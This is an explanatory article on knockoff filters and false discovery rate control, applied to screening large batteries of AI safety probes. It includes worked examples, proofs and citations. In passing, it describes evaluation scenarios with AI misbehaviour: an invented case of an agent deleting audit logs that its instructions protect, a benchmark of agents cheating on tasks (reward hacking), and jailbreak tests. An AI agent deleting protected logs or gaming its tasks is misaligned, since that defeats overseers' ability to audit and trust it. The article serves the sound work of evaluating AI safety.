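# Knockoff filters with side information for screening large batteries of AI safety probes

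## Why does a large battery of safety probes produce false alarms, and what does false discovery control promise?

A knockoff filter is a statistical method that selects findings from a long list of candidates while limiting the expected share of flukes among those selected. Rina Foygel Barber and Emmanuel Candès published the original in 2015. In 2023 Zhimei Ren and Candès published the adaptive knockoff filter, which also uses outside information about each candidate. Both versions compare each measurement with an artificial control, called its knockoff copy, and use the cases where the control scores higher to estimate how many apparent findings are due to chance.

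Before a release, developers and outside evaluators put an AI model through hundreds or thousands of tests for unsafe behaviour, and some results look bad by chance alone. Someone then has to read the transcripts behind the bad results and decide whether the model needs more work, so it matters a good deal whether a tenth or two thirds of those results are false alarms.

### Probes, nulls and chance

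A *probe* tests a model for one unsafe behaviour, usually with a prompt or staged scenario that an evaluator runs several times and scores. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the documentation for an open-source auditing tool, describes a typical set-up. A short written instruction sets the scene, an auditor model plays the user and simulates any tools, the *target model* (the one under test) responds over many turns, and a judge model scores the transcript against a rubric. A *battery* is the full set of probes that an evaluator runs on one model.

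Language models answer with some randomness, so the same probe can pass in one run and fail in the next. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) ran a set of eight Norwegian safety and legal scenarios ten times. For models with their safety training intact, the score from a single run typically differed from the ten-run score by 8.3 points on a 0-to-100 scale. With nine runs, the difference was 0.9 points, partly because the ten runs include those nine.

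A *null* is a hypothesis under which nothing is wrong, such as that the target's true failure rate on a probe is at most 2%. To test it, the evaluator calculates the *p-value*, the probability that a model with a true failure rate of exactly 2% would do at least as badly as the target did. Suppose the target fails 4 of 50 runs. A model with a true rate of 2% would fail 4 or more about 1.8% of the time, so the p-value is 0.018. At the customary 5% level, the evaluator rejects any null with a p-value of 0.05 or less, and so *flags* this probe.

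Testing at the 5% level is reasonable for one probe. But suppose that in a battery of 1,000 probes, 30 have a real safety problem to find and the other 970 are null. The tests will flag about 48 of the null probes by chance. Even if they also catch all 30 real problems, more than 60% of the roughly 78 flags will be false. If they catch only 20, the false share rises to about 70%. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) makes the same calculation for a smaller study, where 60 tests at the 5% level yield about three false positives when there are no real effects.

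Running each probe more times makes real failures easier to detect, but it does not solve this problem, because a null probe at the 2% limit still triggers a 5% test 5% of the time. The figure of 48 is in one respect an upper bound, because probes raise fewer false alarms when the model is well within the limit.

### Which error rate to control

Let $R$ be the number of flagged probes and $V$ the number of those that are truly null. The *false discovery proportion* is $V/R$, counted as zero when nothing is flagged. Nobody can observe it in practice, because nobody knows $V$. What a procedure can control is its average over hypothetical repetitions of the whole exercise, the *false discovery rate* (FDR):

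$$\mathrm{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right].$$

A user picks a target level $q$, say 0.1, and the procedure keeps the FDR at or below it. The FDR is an average, so any single list may still be 20% or 30% false. *A semi-supervised framework for diverse multiple hypothesis testing scenarios* (Freestone, Noble and Keich, 2024) describes a stricter alternative, false discovery exceedance control, which limits the probability that the proportion of false discoveries in a list exceeds a chosen threshold.

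The *family-wise error rate*, the probability of even one false flag in the battery, is a stricter criterion than the FDR. The simplest way to control it is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 1,000 probes, a p-value must be at most 0.00005 instead of 0.05.

The usual way to control the FDR is the procedure that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. Sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(m)}$, find the largest rank $r$ for which

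$$p_{(r)} \le \frac{r}{m}\,q,$$

and flag the $r$ probes with the smallest p-values, or none if no rank qualifies. The reasoning is short: a cutoff of $rq/m$ lets through at most about $rq$ null probes by chance, which is a fraction $q$ of the $r$ flags. With 1,000 probes and $q = 0.1$, a list of 30 flags needs a 30th p-value of 0.003 or less, and at that cutoff chance supplies about three. The guarantee holds for independent p-values and, as *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, for p-values with a particular kind of positive dependence.

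The choice between these rules has a price. Suppose that each of the 1,000 probes gets 50 runs, that the target fails each null probe exactly 2% of the time, and that it fails each of the 30 unsafe ones 10% of the time. The binomial distribution then gives these expected results:

| Rule | Failures needed in 50 runs | False alarms (of 970) | Unsafe probes found (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, 5% level | 4 | 17 | 22.5 |
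| Benjamini–Hochberg, q = 0.1 | 6 | 0.5 | 11.5 |
| Bonferroni, 5% level | 8 | below 0.01 | 3.7 |

(The uncorrected rule gives 17 false alarms here and not 48 because failures come in whole numbers. Three failures are too few for the 5% level, and a null probe reaches four only 1.8% of the time.)

Bonferroni nearly eliminates false alarms but misses nearly nine in ten of the real problems. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in an audit of how models treat combinations of personal attributes, using data with planted effects. In one set of regressions, Benjamini–Hochberg recovered more of the planted effects than the family-wise corrections did, but with much lower precision, meaning that a smaller share of its flags were real.

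For screening, controlling the FDR is usually better than controlling the family-wise error rate. A flag leads someone to read transcripts, so a false flag takes about an hour to check, while a missed behaviour may ship with the model. The family-wise rate is more suitable where a single flag would block a release or go into a public accusation. The two rates are equal for a model with nothing wrong with it, because every flag is then false and the false discovery proportion is 1 whenever there is any flag. Controlling the FDR at $q = 0.1$ therefore means that such a model gets no flags at least 90% of the time.

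The guarantee also depends on which tests the evaluator counts as one family. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026) declares 252 comparisons as its main family and treats its other questions as separate families. An evaluator who corrects within each hazard category gets a guarantee for each category's list but not for the pooled list, so evaluators need to settle the grouping before they see the results.

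FDR control covers only the flagged probes. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that "Non-significance after correction is not an equivalence result." In the table above, Benjamini–Hochberg leaves 18 or 19 unsafe probes unflagged, yet its FDR guarantee still holds.

### What a flag means depends on the null

"Nothing is wrong" can mean several things. One is the *fixed-tolerance null*, under which the target fails the probe no more often than some set rate, such as the 2% above. MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILuminate safety benchmark, takes a similar approach when it rates chat systems from low to high risk by the percentage of prompts they mishandle.

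A *reference null* is the hypothesis that the target fails no more often than a *reference model*, whose scores serve as the control. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, AILuminate version 1.0 also uses reference models, comparing a system's count of violating responses with the counts of several openly available models of at most 15 billion parameters.

A *prompt-feature null* is the hypothesis that a feature of the prompt's wording or circumstances has no effect on the outcome, given the other features.

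An invented example shows how far apart the answers can be. A scenario tests whether an agent deletes audit logs that its instructions protect. The evaluator runs it 800 times, in versions that vary two features: whether the user claims to have a manager's approval, and whether the agent has a command line. The agent fails 50 times, or 6.25%, as follows:

| | Approval claimed | No approval claimed |
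|---|---|---|
| Command line | 32 of 320 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| No command line | 2 of 80 (2.5%) | 8 of 320 (2.5%) |

With a tolerance of 2%, the probe is clearly flagged because the p-value is far below one in a million. With a tolerance of 5%, the p-value is about 0.07, so the probe is not flagged at the 5% level. If the reference model failed 56 times in 800, the target did slightly better and there is nothing to flag. If the reference is an older, more cautious model with 24 failures, the p-value is about 0.001 and the probe is flagged again.

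Within each row of the table, a claim of approval makes no difference to the failure rate. Taken alone, the claim seems to double the rate, from 4% to 8.5%, with a p-value near 0.01. This is because most prompts that contain the claim also supply a command line, which quadruples the failure rate whether or not the prompt claims approval. The condition "given the other features" distinguishes the claim from the command line.

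*Measurement Under Selection* (2026) uses a similar test. For each descriptor of the test examples, it shuffles the model's errors among the examples 499,999 times and counts how often a shuffle produces a difference in error rate at least as large as in the real data. However, its null hypothesis is that the descriptor is unrelated to the errors, without adjusting for other descriptors. If applied to each descriptor separately at the 5% level, the test would flag the claim of approval in the example.

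When a judge model assigns the scores, testing against the reference null seems more reliable than testing against a fixed tolerance. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, describes a judge that scores nearly every transcript on every dimension, including ones unlikely to apply. The absolute scores therefore partly reflect the mix of scenarios, and Anthropic considers them useful mainly for comparing models. However, a target that is as bad as its reference can pass a test against the reference null.

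A comparison of two models can also turn up many differences that have little to do with safety. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) compared a base model with a modified version across 135 behavioural categories. A language model proposed one difference per category, and the researchers tested each on fresh responses, using Benjamini–Hochberg at $q = 0.05$. When the modified model had been trained on another model's reasoning traces, an average of 108 of the 135 differences passed. The null hypothesis was that the responses do not differ in the proposed way, so a pass shows a change in behaviour, which could be good or bad.

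### The batteries of 2026, and what evaluators know besides the scores

For the September system card, Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions on each model, using about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios that cover attempted misuse, opportunities for the model to misbehave on its own initiative, and routine use. The April 2026 audit of Claude Mythos Preview used 2,300 sessions and about 1,150 scenarios, so the audit nearly doubled in size in five months. The judge scores several dozen dimensions, from help with biological weapons to sycophancy, producing tens of thousands of scenario-and-dimension results per model.

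The published charts average each dimension over all the sessions, with 95% intervals. These averages can be quite precise but give little information about any one scenario, which gets about two sessions. An evaluator who treats each dimension as a hypothesis has several dozen tests, each with plenty of data. Treating each scenario as a hypothesis is much harder, because it means 2,100 tests with almost no repetition.

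AILuminate is larger and simpler. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports 59,624 test prompts for the whole family of benchmarks, across 12 hazard categories. The family includes safety tests in English, French and Chinese and separate jailbreak tests, which try to talk a model past its safeguards. If every prompt were its own test at the 5% level, a model with nothing wrong could produce nearly 3,000 false alarms. MLCommons grades on totals, which avoids this problem but doesn't show which prompts reveal a fault in the model.

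The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record run by the security company Gray Swan, listed 17 benchmarks in nine risk areas in December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averages results across 25 scenarios.

All three evaluators run the same tests on many models. AILuminate's figures cover 109 models, and Gray Swan has results for 54 on its chemical and biological misuse benchmarks. Anthropic has also used Petri to run the same 362 investigations on models from several developers. When a new model arrives, the evaluator already knows which probes earlier models failed.

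Such knowledge is called *side information*, which means anything known about a hypothesis, besides its own test result, that helps to tell real effects from nulls. Examples include a probe's hazard category and how its author found the attack. Evaluators keep much of this information private. Gray Swan withholds its benchmark items to keep them out of training data, and Anthropic limits what it publishes about its internal scenarios for a similar reason.

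Suppose a new model fails two probes equally often, in 5 of 50 runs each, but 40 of the last 54 models failed the first probe and none failed the second. Benjamini–Hochberg ranks the two probes equally because it uses only p-values. An evaluator who moves the first one up by hand after seeing the new model's results loses the false discovery guarantee. The adaptive filter of Ren and Candès lets the evaluator build this kind of judgement into the procedure. Freestone and colleagues describe it as the first method based on contests between scores and controls that can learn from arbitrary side information.

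## How does a knockoff filter tell real findings from chance ones?

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs p-values. The binomial distribution provides them for a single failure rate, but they are much harder to obtain when testing whether one prompt feature matters given all the others. In *Panning for Gold*, Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) simulated logistic regressions with 500 observations and 200 features. The usual p-values for a feature with no effect fell below 5% in 17 to 19% of the simulations, and below 0.1% about 15 to 23 times as often as they should have.

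A knockoff filter does not need p-values. It compares each feature's score with that of a knockoff copy, which has no effect on the outcome. A copy can therefore outscore its feature only by luck, and the number of copies that do so helps estimate how many features outscored their copies by luck.

### Knockoff copies

Barber and Candès designed the filter to find which of many features affect an outcome (*Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, 2014; journal version 2015). The filter's nulls are the same kind as the prompt-feature null described earlier.

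In the audit-log example, the claim of a manager's approval seemed to matter only because it usually appeared with a command line. A good control for the claim must therefore have the same connection with the command line. A shuffled copy, which assigns the same number of claims to runs at random, lacks that connection, so it shows no difference in failure rates. The real claim would show a clearly larger difference than the copy and look like a finding.

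A *knockoff copy* has to be related to the other features in the same way as the original is. Write $X = (X_1, \dots, X_p)$ for the features, $\tilde X = (\tilde X_1, \dots, \tilde X_p)$ for their copies and $Y$ for the outcome. Candès and colleagues require two properties:

$$(X, \tilde X)_{\mathrm{swap}(S)} \overset{d}{=} (X, \tilde X) \ \text{ for every set } S \text{ of features}, \qquad \tilde X \perp Y \mid X.$$

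The first property, *exchangeability*, means that swapping any set of features with their copies does not change the joint distribution of the whole table. The second means that the copies carry no information about the outcome beyond what the originals carry. It holds automatically if whoever makes the copies does not look at the outcomes.

For the audit-log scenario, suppose the evaluator chooses each run's version at random, so that half the prompts supply a command line and the claim's presence matches the command line's 80% of the time. The evaluator can then make exact copies in two steps:

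1. Draw the claim's copy afresh, given only the command line. The copy is "present" with probability 0.8 if there is a command line and 0.2 if there is none.
2. Draw the command line's copy given the claim and the claim's copy. It is present with probability 16/17 if both are present, 1/17 if both are absent, and 1/2 if they disagree.

The expected failure rates are then as follows:

| | Failure rate when present | Failure rate when absent | Gap (points) |
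|---|---|---|---|
| Approval claim | 8.5% | 4.0% | 4.5 |
| Its knockoff copy | 8.5% | 4.0% | 4.5 |
| Its shuffled copy | 6.25% | 6.25% | 0 |
| Command line | 10.0% | 2.5% | 7.5 |
| Its knockoff copy | 8.2% | 4.3% | 4.0 |

The claim and its knockoff copy have the same misleading gap, so neither has an advantage. The command line, which does matter, has a larger gap than its copy.

Candès and colleagues introduced this recipe, which draws each copy in turn, given the other features and the copies already drawn. They prove that it works for any number of features but warn that the calculations can become complicated. If the features are independent, a fresh random draw of each one is enough.

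An exact duplicate of a feature would also satisfy both properties, but it would always tie with the original. A useful copy therefore differs from its original as much as the first property allows. When features are strongly correlated, copies must stay similar to their originals, which makes real effects harder to detect.

Barber and Candès compared shuffled copies with knockoff copies in a simulation with 300 observations of 100 correlated features, 30 of which had real effects. The target FDR was 20%. Over 1,000 trials, the actual FDR was 45.61% with shuffled copies and 12.29% with knockoff copies.

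### What must be known and what may stay unknown

The 2014 version treats the features as fixed numbers and makes no assumption about where they came from. If $\mathbf{X}$ is the table of feature values, with each column scaled to length one, and $\Sigma = \mathbf{X}^\top \mathbf{X}$, then the table of copies $\tilde{\mathbf{X}}$ must satisfy

$$\tilde{\mathbf{X}}^\top \tilde{\mathbf{X}} = \Sigma, \qquad \mathbf{X}^\top \tilde{\mathbf{X}} = \Sigma - \mathrm{diag}(s).$$

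The copies are correlated with each other just as the originals are, and each copy is correlated with the other originals just as its own original is. Only the correlation between a feature and its own copy, $1 - s_j$, can vary, and the construction makes it as small as possible. The method relies on a strong assumption that the outcome is a weighted sum of the features plus normally distributed noise. It also requires more observations than features.

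The outcome assumption need not hold perfectly. Barber and Candès used real data on 319 HIV mutations in 747 virus samples to simulate an outcome that depended on 20 of the mutations, plus noise with far more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. With a target FDR of 20%, the filter's FDR was 20.31%, while Benjamini–Hochberg's was 25.47%.

A safety evaluator would have trouble defending this assumption, since nobody knows the formula that relates a prompt's features to a language model's failures. The *model-X* version of Candès and colleagues reverses the requirements, which their paper describes as a decision to "merely shift the burden of knowledge." The analyst must know the joint distribution of the features, and the observations must be independent draws. The outcome can depend on the features in any way, and there may be more features than observations.

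Candès and colleagues describe several situations in which the feature distribution is easier to know than the outcome's behaviour. In gene knockout and crossing experiments, the experimenter controls the feature distribution. In other fields, the analyst can estimate it from plentiful data on the features without outcomes. Their early experiments suggest that the filter still works reasonably well with an estimate. On data from a British study of Crohn's disease, the filter made twice as many discoveries as the original analysis.

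By the same reasoning, an evaluator who assembles prompts from randomly chosen parts knows the feature distribution exactly, while one who collects prompts from real conversations has to estimate it.

### Importance scores and the W statistic

The analyst fits one model to the original features and their copies together and computes an importance score $Z_j$ for each feature $j$ and $\tilde Z_j$ for its copy. Barber and Candès mostly use the Lasso, a regression with a penalty that keeps most features out of the model. As the penalty falls, features enter one by one, and a feature's score is the penalty at which it first enters. In the model-X version, almost any method can produce the scores, including a random forest, as long as it treats originals and copies alike.

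The *W statistic* combines the two scores into one signed number. A simple choice is $W_j = Z_j - \tilde Z_j$, and another is the larger of the two scores, with a plus sign if the original scored higher and a minus sign if the copy did. The statistic must be *antisymmetric*, meaning that swapping a feature with its copy reverses the sign of its $W_j$ and changes nothing else. In the audit-log example, with the gap in failure rates as the importance score, the command line's W averages about +3.5 points. The claim's W averages zero, and its sign in any one experiment is due to noise.

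The signs of null features behave like independent fair coin flips. We can see why by imagining that someone secretly swaps a null feature with its copy throughout the data.

- By exchangeability, the table of features and copies has the same distribution as before.
- The outcome is also related to the table in the same way as before, because it depends on neither the null feature nor the copy once the other features are known.
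- By antisymmetry, the swap has nevertheless reversed the sign of the feature's W.

A null feature's W statistic is therefore equally likely to be positive or negative. The same argument applies to any set of null features at once, so every pattern of signs among the nulls is equally likely. This holds even given the magnitudes of all the W statistics and the signs of those for real effects, because the swap changes neither. A large magnitude on a null feature therefore doesn't help predict its sign.

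### The competition form

The remaining steps do not require regression. In the more general *competition* form, each hypothesis has a target score, which measures the evidence against the null, and a decoy score from its control. Freestone and colleagues describe a procedure that keeps only a label showing which score was higher and a "winning score", which can be either the margin between the two scores or the larger score. The label is the sign of W, and the winning score is its magnitude.

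Proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, used this approach years before the knockoff filter existed. A mass spectrometer produces a spectrum for each protein fragment (peptide), and software looks for the peptide that fits it best. *Multiple competition-based FDR control for peptide detection* (2019) explains how the field checks these matches against decoys, which are made by shuffling or reversing the real peptide sequences. The software also finds the best-fitting decoy for each spectrum, and it reports a match only if the real peptide scores higher than that decoy and above a threshold. The number of decoys that win with scores above the threshold estimates the number of wrong matches reported.

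According to *Challenging targets or describing mismatches?* (2022), no statistical theory supported this idea when it first appeared, and other groups soon proposed searching the two databases separately to stay closer to established theory. Rajchert and Keich (2022), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Competition*, credit the later proofs to Barber and Candès and, independently, to *A theoretical foundation of the target-decoy search strategy* (2015).

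The same form could fit a battery of safety probes, with the target model's failure rate on each probe as the target score and the reference model's as the decoy score. The guarantee would then depend on whether null probes produce fair coin flips. *Group Competition Test* (Deng and Fu, 2025) divides this condition into three parts: the null labels must be independent of each other, of the labels of the real effects, and of the winning scores.

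Small departures do limited harm. Deng and Fu prove that if each null's chance of winning stays within $\varepsilon$ of one half, whatever the other results are, the FDR is at most

$$q \cdot \frac{1 + 2\varepsilon}{1 - 2\varepsilon}.$$

With $q = 0.2$ and winning chances between 45% and 55%, the bound rises to 0.244.

### The stopping rule

Suppose an evaluator flags every hypothesis whose W is at least some threshold $t$. Some of these are nulls that won by luck. Since null signs are fair coin flips, about as many nulls should have a W of $-t$ or lower, and those are visible as negatives. The filter therefore estimates the false discovery proportion as

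$$\widehat{\mathrm{FDP}}(t) = \frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\max(\#\{j : W_j \ge t\},\, 1)},$$

or one plus the number of negatives, divided by the number of positives. It uses the smallest threshold at which this estimate is at most $q$, and flags the positives at or above it. If no threshold qualifies, it flags nothing. The estimate leans towards caution, because a real effect sometimes loses to its control and adds to the negatives. Barber and Candès prove that the resulting FDR is at most $q$, for any number of hypotheses and any strength of the real effects.

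As an example, take 20 probes and $q = 0.2$. A plus means that the target model did worse than its control, and a minus that the control did worse. From the largest magnitude to the smallest, the signs are

+ + + − + + − + + − + + − + − − + − + −

The estimate falls with each plus and rises with each minus, so it can reach a low point only just before a minus or at the end. The table gives the estimate at these points, along with the ratio without the added 1.

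| Probes included | Positives | Negatives | (1 + negatives) / positives | Negatives / positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 7 | 2 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 12 | 9 | 3 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 14 | 10 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 17 | 11 | 6 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| 19 | 12 | 7 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 12 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The lowest value is 1/3, after three probes, so the filter flags nothing. The target did worse on 12 of the 20 probes, including the top three, but chance could produce either result. Twenty flips of a fair coin give 12 or more heads about a quarter of the time, and the first three flips are all heads one time in eight.

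### Why the estimate adds 1

Without the added 1, the rule would stop after six probes and flag five of them. That result would be unreliable because the filter searches many thresholds for one that looks good, and a lucky run of pluses at the top can make a threshold look better than it is. Rajchert and Keich explain the 1 as a correction for the bias from this search.

A battery of 20 null probes shows the bias, since every flag is false and the FDR is therefore the probability of flagging anything. Without the 1 in the numerator, a single plus at the top is enough to trigger a flag, because the ratio is then 0/1. The rule would raise false alarms in about 52% of such batteries, against a target of 20%. Adding the 1 lowers this to about 3.4%.

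Barber and Candès's guarantee for the version without the 1 covers a modified error rate, which divides the number of false flags by the total number of flags plus $1/q$. At $q = 0.2$, this adds five to the denominator. That makes little difference for a list of 200 flags, but a list of five flags, all false, counts as only 50% false.

The difference also appeared in simulations with 1,000 features, 30 of them real, and a target FDR of 20%. When neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.9, both versions typically made fewer than five discoveries, and the FDR without the 1 was 26.67%. When the features were uncorrelated, the version without the 1 found 67.5% of the real effects and had an FDR of 18.72%. Adding the 1 reduced these figures to 61.5% and 15.05%. Benjamini–Hochberg found 48.9% of the real effects.

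A smaller constant could give more discoveries, but Rajchert and Keich show that any constant small enough to do so loses the guarantee of FDR control at the usual target levels of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. At $q = 0.2$, a constant between 0.8 and 1 gives the same flags as 1 because the counts are whole numbers. For any constant of 0.8 or less, they can construct a set of hypotheses on which the FDR exceeds the target. In their simulations at $q = 0.05$, a constant of 0.95 already seemed to fail to control the FDR with about 300 hypotheses.

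### What the filter gains by pooling the contests

A contest with one control is weak evidence by itself. If the null is true, the target score wins half the time, so the p-value for a win can never be below 1/2. Lee, Barber and colleagues (2026), in *Compound p-values for competition-based testing*, show how the filter gets useful results from such crude comparisons. They prove that the stopping rule is the same as running Benjamini–Hochberg on a special set of p-values. A hypothesis that loses its contest gets a value of 1. One that wins gets

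$$\tilde p_j = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls that won with a score at least as high}}{m},$$

where $m$ is the number of hypotheses. These are *compound* p-values, which means that they need to be accurate only in total across the nulls and may be too small for some individual hypotheses.

In the 20-probe example, the top three probes each get a value of 1/20, or 0.05. Benjamini–Hochberg requires values of at most 0.03 to flag three probes at $q = 0.2$, so it also flags nothing. In a battery of 1,000 probes, the top probe could have a value as low as 0.001.

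The competition form compares each score with its own control first, so a null probe has the same chance of winning whether its normal failure rate is high or low. An evaluator could instead pool all the control scores and compare every target score with the pool, but Lee and colleagues point out that this can fail badly when null scores vary from one hypothesis to another. For example, a 10% failure rate might be normal for a difficult jailbreak probe but alarming for a routine request.

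The method also works with several controls per hypothesis, such as several reference models. With $n$ controls, a null target score has a $1/(n+1)$ chance of beating them all, so each contest won by a control counts as $1/n$ of a false discovery, and the added 1 also becomes $1/n$. With five controls, three target wins at the top would give an estimate of 1/15 instead of 1/3, but each win would be harder. The FDR guarantee is exact if every hypothesis has the same number of controls. If the numbers differ, Lee and colleagues can prove only a looser bound, although the FDR often stayed within the target level in their experiments.

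### The order of the hypotheses

The filter uses the magnitudes of the W statistics only to order the hypotheses. *Knockoffs with Side Information* (Ren and Candès, 2020) describes the filter as starting with all the hypotheses and removing them one at a time, smallest magnitude first. It stops as soon as the estimate for those that remain is at most $q$, and flags the remaining positives. A filter that removed more of the negatives early could stop sooner and flag more. But it cannot use the signs to choose what to remove, since it could then remove every negative first and flag whatever was left. The magnitudes are safe to use because they give no information about the signs of the nulls, and the adaptive filter relies on side information that meets the same condition.

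## How can side information reorder the hypotheses without loosening the guarantee?

The order in which a knockoff filter discards hypotheses can determine whether it flags any. The ordinary filter orders them by the magnitude of W alone. Ren and Candès prove that the guarantee still holds when the analyst also uses side information and revises the order while the filter is running, as long as the order does not depend on signs that are still hidden.

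### The algorithm

The adaptive filter starts with a W statistic and some side information for each hypothesis. It leaves out any hypothesis whose W is exactly zero. In a safety battery, these would be the probes that the target model and the reference model failed equally often. It then repeats three steps:

1. Calculate the usual estimate, (1 + negatives) / positives, for the remaining hypotheses.
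2. If the result is at most $q$, stop and flag all the remaining positives.
3. Otherwise, discard the least promising of the remaining hypotheses and reveal its sign.

If the hypotheses run out before the estimate reaches $q$, the filter flags nothing.

To choose the least promising hypothesis in step 3, the filter can use:

- the magnitudes of all the W statistics
- all the side information
- the signs of the hypotheses it has already discarded
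- the number of positives and the number of negatives among those that remain

The ordering rule cannot use the sign of any particular hypothesis that remains. The ordinary filter is a special case, in which the least promising hypothesis is always the one with the smallest magnitude.

The rule in step 3 doesn't have to be a formula. An evaluator could choose each probe by judgement, as long as nothing she has seen hints at the hidden signs, which rules out anyone who has already read the new model's transcripts. The rule can also involve chance, as many machine learning methods do. Ren and Candès treat the random numbers as extra side information.

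The idea of revealing the data bit by bit comes from AdaPT, an earlier method by Lei and Fithian that works with p-values.

### The 20-probe example, reordered

In the earlier example, the signs of the 20 probes, from the largest magnitude to the smallest, were

+ + + − + + − + + − + + − + − − + − + −

and the ordinary filter flagged nothing at $q = 0.2$. Number the probes 1 to 20 in this order, and suppose that other models have failed probes 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 13. Before seeing any signs, the evaluator decides to discard the 12 probes that other models passed, smallest magnitude first, and then to work through the other eight in the same way.

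| Probes discarded so far | Positives left | Negatives left | (1 + negatives) / positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 8 | 0.75 |
| 20, 19, 18, 17, 16, 15, 14 | 9 | 4 | 0.56 |
| 12 and 11 as well | 7 | 4 | 0.71 |
| 10, 7 and 4 as well | 7 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 13 as well | 7 | 0 | 0.14 |

After the last discard the estimate is 1/7, so the filter stops and flags probes 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9. The scores are the same as before, and only the order has changed.

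Ordering the probes by earlier models' results favors familiar failures, so it can miss new ones. Five of the discarded probes (11, 12, 14, 17 and 19) had positive signs, and some of them may reflect real problems that no earlier model had.

The result also depends on probe 13, which other models failed but where the reference model did worse than the target. It has the smallest magnitude of the eight, so the filter discards it first. If it had the largest, the filter would keep it to the end, so the estimate could never fall below 2/7 and the filter would flag nothing.

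Bad side information can lose discoveries in the same way. If the evaluator had the history backwards and discarded those eight probes first, the remaining 12 would be seven negatives and five positives, and the filter would again flag nothing.

### Why the false discovery rate stays under control

The proof still requires the null signs to be independent fair coin flips, now conditional on the side information as well as the magnitudes and the signs of the real effects. This condition is called *sign symmetry*. Barber and Candès developed the argument for the ordinary filter, and Hemerik (2026) gives a compact version in *Multiple Testing*. This argument carries over to the adaptive filter almost unchanged.

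After $k$ discards, let $V^+_k$ be the number of remaining nulls with positive signs and $V^-_k$ the number with negative signs. Let $R_k$ and $N_k$ be the numbers of all remaining positives and negatives, including the real effects. If the filter stops after $T$ discards, it flags $R_T$ hypotheses, of which $V^+_T$ are false discoveries. The false discovery proportion is therefore

$$\frac{V^+_T}{R_T} = \frac{V^+_T}{1 + V^-_T} \cdot \frac{1 + V^-_T}{R_T} \le \frac{V^+_T}{1 + V^-_T} \cdot \frac{1 + N_T}{R_T} \le q \cdot \frac{V^+_T}{1 + V^-_T}.$$

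The first inequality holds because the negative nulls are only some of the negatives. The second is the stopping rule. If the filter never stops, it flags nothing and the proportion is zero. It remains to show that the ratio

$$M_k = \frac{V^+_k}{1 + V^-_k}$$

has an expected value of at most 1 when the filter stops.

**One discard.** The ratio changes only when the filter discards a null. Suppose that $a$ positive nulls and $b$ negative nulls remain. The filter may know these counts, but every arrangement of the signs among these nulls is equally likely. Whichever null it picks is therefore positive with probability $a/(a+b)$. If $b$ is at least 1, the expected value of the ratio after the discard is

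$$\frac{a}{a+b} \cdot \frac{a-1}{1+b} + \frac{b}{a+b} \cdot \frac{a}{b} = \frac{a}{1+b},$$

which is the same as before. With six positive and three negative nulls, for example, the ratio is 6/4, or 1.5. It falls to 1.25 with probability 2/3 and rises to 2 with probability 1/3, for an average of 1.5. If there are no negative nulls left, the next null must be positive and the ratio can only fall.

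A *supermartingale* is a quantity whose expected next value is never above its current value. By the optional stopping theorem, a stopping rule that uses only what has already been revealed cannot raise the quantity's expected value above its starting value. The filter's stopping rule meets this condition because it uses only the counts.

**The start.** With $n$ nulls, $V^+_0$ is the number of heads in $n$ fair coin flips, so

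$$\mathbb{E}[M_0] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{2^n}\binom{n}{i}\frac{i}{n-i+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{2^n}\binom{n}{i-1} = 1 - \frac{1}{2^n}.$$

This is less than 1, so the FDR is at most $q$. (The proof displayed in the 2020 preprint swaps the two null counts in its last lines. The positive nulls belong on top, as here.)

Side information affects only which hypothesis the filter picks, and the calculation for one discard has the same result for every null the filter could pick. The guarantee therefore holds even if the side information is wrong. Ren and Candès write, "Wrong models do not hurt FDR control!" In a battery of 20 null probes, for instance, the signs are fair coin flips in any permitted order the filter reveals them, so the probability of a false alarm at $q = 0.2$ is still about 3.4%, as with the ordinary filter.

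Side information that contains clues about the null signs would break sign symmetry, and the proof would no longer apply.

### Four ways to choose the least promising hypothesis

A null probe is equally likely to have a positive or negative sign, whether earlier models passed or failed it. So if most of the discarded probes in a group have positive signs, real effects must be common among them. Suppose that 50% of the discarded probes that earlier models passed had negative signs, compared with 30% of those that earlier models failed. If real effects always have positive signs, then about 60% of the discarded probes that earlier models failed are null, compared with all of those that earlier models passed. The filter should then discard the remaining probes that earlier models passed before it discards those that earlier models failed.

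Ren and Candès offer four filters that learn such patterns. Three of them predict signs directly by fitting a model to the discarded hypotheses, whose signs are known. They then discard the remaining hypothesis that seems most likely to have a negative sign.

The *logistic filter* is the simplest. As Ren and Candès describe it, the probability of a negative sign is

$$P(W_j < 0) = \frac{e^{\beta_0 + \beta_1 |W_j| + \beta_2 U_j}}{1 + e^{\beta_0 + \beta_1 |W_j| + \beta_2 U_j}},$$

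where $U_j$ is the side information for hypothesis $j$, and the filter estimates the three coefficients from the data. If $U_j$ is the number of earlier models that failed the probe, a negative $\beta_2$ means that more failures make a negative sign less likely. The filter assumes that each additional failure changes the log-odds by the same amount.

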